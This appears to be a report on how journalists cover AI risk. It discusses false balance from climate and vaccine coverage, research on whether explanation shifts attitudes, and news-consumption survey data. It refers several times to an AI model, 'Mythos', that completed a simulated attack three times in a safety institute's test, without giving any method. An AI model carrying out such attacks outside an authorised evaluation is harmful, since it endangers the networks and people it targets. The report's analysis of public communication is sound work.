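Reporters often try to be fair by quoting one expert on each side, but this can mislead readers about how much experts disagree, a problem critics call false balance. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined 636 articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural variation could explain it. Climate scientists were nowhere near evenly divided, so these articles gave readers a false picture of the science.

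Later experiments found that false balance does affect readers. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, gave students different articles about the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. Those who read a balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to think experts were divided.

A story that quotes one expert from each side can mislead readers about how much experts agree, even if it also says how many hold each view, because vivid quotes seem to outweigh the numbers. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) gave all participants a complete count of the experts on each side, and gave some of them a comment from one expert on each side as well. Those who saw the comments were worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from issues without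 one.

AI experts disagree about the risk of catastrophe, and no side has anything like the agreement that climate scientists had reached. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey were split over whether the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction was at least 10 percent. Climate scientists were also explaining warming that had already begun, whereas forecasts of extinction concern systems that don't exist yet. Quoting one worried and one unworried researcher is therefore often fair. A reporter trying to avoid the false balance of past climate coverage could make the opposite mistake, treating one camp's view as the consensus and leaving the other out.

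False balance is still possible on narrower questions. Nobody seriously disputes that Mythos completed the simulation three times. If a reporter answered that result with a quote from somebody who thinks chatbots only predict words, readers would think the result itself was in dispute. People actually disagreed about what it meant for companies with proper defences, and the best people to ask about that are those who defend company networks. Reporters can avoid a lot of confusion by separating what testers observed from what people expect to happen.

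When reporting predictions, journalists can help by giving the range of expert opinion and saying where the person quoted falls within it. In September, CNN could have told viewers that Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent was above the median in the largest survey of researchers, though far from unusual, and that Gary Marcus's flat denial concerned only the years before 2030. Koehler's result suggests that this would help less than one might hope, but it would still be better than leaving viewers to judge by who sounded more confident.

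How journalists label people also matters. Kapoor and Narayanan list several pitfalls, including presenting people who explain AI's limitations as "skeptics" who can't see its potential. Calling a worried researcher a "doomer" does much the same thing, because readers form an impression of the speaker before they hear the argument.

### Does explaining AI change what people think of it?

Research in other fields suggests that better explanations will improve knowledge more than they change attitudes. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) combined nearly 200 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more about science were slightly more positive about it. This correlation gives the deficit model a little support, but it was much too weak to explain most of the differences in opinion.

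Knowledge can even increase disagreement. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012), Kahan and colleagues surveyed 1,540 Americans. The gap in concern about climate change between people of different cultural and political outlooks was widest among those who understood science and numbers best, and this group was not the most worried overall. Presumably people who are good with evidence can more easily find support for what they already believe.

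But some explanations do change minds. *Climate Change Conceptual Change* (Ranney and Clark, 2016) found that a 400-word text on how greenhouse gases trap heat improved readers' understanding and made them more likely to accept that global warming is real. It may have helped that the text explained a mechanism many people had never heard of, instead of repeating that scientists agree. The equivalent for AI might be a short account of how developers train a model and why they can't fully predict what it will do.

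In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a short video on how language models work made people less likely to accept self-contradictory answers, which hints at what such an account might achieve. That skill is useful, but it differs from scoring higher on a knowledge test, and the result doesn't show whether explanation makes people more or less worried about AI. In the study by Hou and colleagues, participants who read explicit warnings of catastrophe changed some of their opinions, but those articles argued for a conclusion.

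The aim of these remedies should be that a reader can explain roughly what the institute tested and what it found, whether or not the public ends up more worried. Some groups might still judge the result by her level of alarm, with a campaign group seeing too little as a failure and a developer seeing any as one. But a reader may understand the Mythos result perfectly and decide that companies should improve their defences, that the government should restrict such models, or that the matter doesn't concern her.

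### Who would see better coverage?

Probably less than half the public would seek out coverage of AI safety research. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) draws on a survey of about 97,500 people in 48 countries and territories. The share who were very or extremely interested in news fell from 59 percent in 2021 to just under 46 percent. Forty-two percent sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29 percent in 2017.

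Many people who see better reporting won't believe it. In a survey that has asked about trust in news since 2015, only 37 percent of respondents trusted most news most of the time, the lowest figure so far. The figure was 25 percent in the United States and 15 percent among Americans on the political right. Trust in the most widely used individual outlets has held up better, so people may be more likely to believe a careful story in a newspaper they already read.

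Survey answers suggest that people want careful reporting. Of 1,036 American adults surveyed in July and August 2026, 71 percent said it was very or extremely important that factual information explain how it was gathered, and 63 percent that it give more than one viewpoint (AP-NORC Center, *State of the Facts 2026*, 2026). Forty-nine percent were very likely to consider something factual if scientists had verified it, compared with 19 percent for federal agencies, 17 percent for the media and 13 percent for businesses. If people mean what they say, a story about a developer's safety test would gain more from an independent scientist's comment than from a second quote from the company. But people don't always act on such preferences, and the figure for scientists has fallen from 63 percent in 2020.

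Some demand for information about AI is unmet. In the same survey, 34 percent found it difficult to get information about AI's impact on society, and only 22 percent found it easy. But 64 percent said they had at some point felt the need to limit how much news they took in about government and politics, because of overload or fatigue. More stories about AI could add to the overload, which is an argument for publishing a few good ones and updating them.

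People also increasingly get their news somewhere other than a newspaper's site. In the Reuters Institute survey, 54 percent used social media and video networks for news, compared with 51 percent who used news organisations' own sites and apps. Most users of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok said they generally saw news there only while doing something else. Someone scrolling past may see only a headline and one sentence, and so miss any conditions that appear in the fourth paragraph. If a video's narrator says "simulated" in the first sentence, the word will probably survive when somebody cuts the clip to 20 seconds.

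Ten percent of respondents to the survey for the Reuters Institute's 2026 Digital News Report used chatbots for news each week, up from 7 percent a year earlier. In *Digital News Report 2026. Episode 1* (2026), the institute's podcast about the survey, co-author Richard Fletcher says these users mostly use chatbots alongside other sources. They also tend to follow the news closely already, so chatbots are not yet reaching many of the people journalists miss. Chatbots could be good at explaining an evaluation, because a confused reader can ask what a sandbox is. The ability to ask follow-up questions was the most popular feature among people who used chatbots for news.

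A chatbot summarising a story may drop the conditions of a test, as a hurried reporter might, and few people would notice. Forty-two percent of people who used chatbots for news said they always or often clicked through to the original source, but the true share may be lower, since people's reports of their own habits are unreliable. The regular chatbot users whom CNTI interviewed tended to check an answer only when it contradicted what they already thought or when a mistake would be costly. A news item about a simulated attack in Britain is unlikely to prompt a check for either reason. Many of them also corrected a chatbot's mistakes and carried on, but did not have the same patience with a news article.

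Evaluators who want to reach more people could brief video creators as well as reporters. In the Reuters Institute survey, 46 percent of respondents got some news from creators or influencers, whom people described as easier to understand than traditional outlets but less trustworthy. Only 3 percent relied on creators alone, so a creator who explained the Mythos test well would mostly reach people who also see other news and might recognise the next headline about it.
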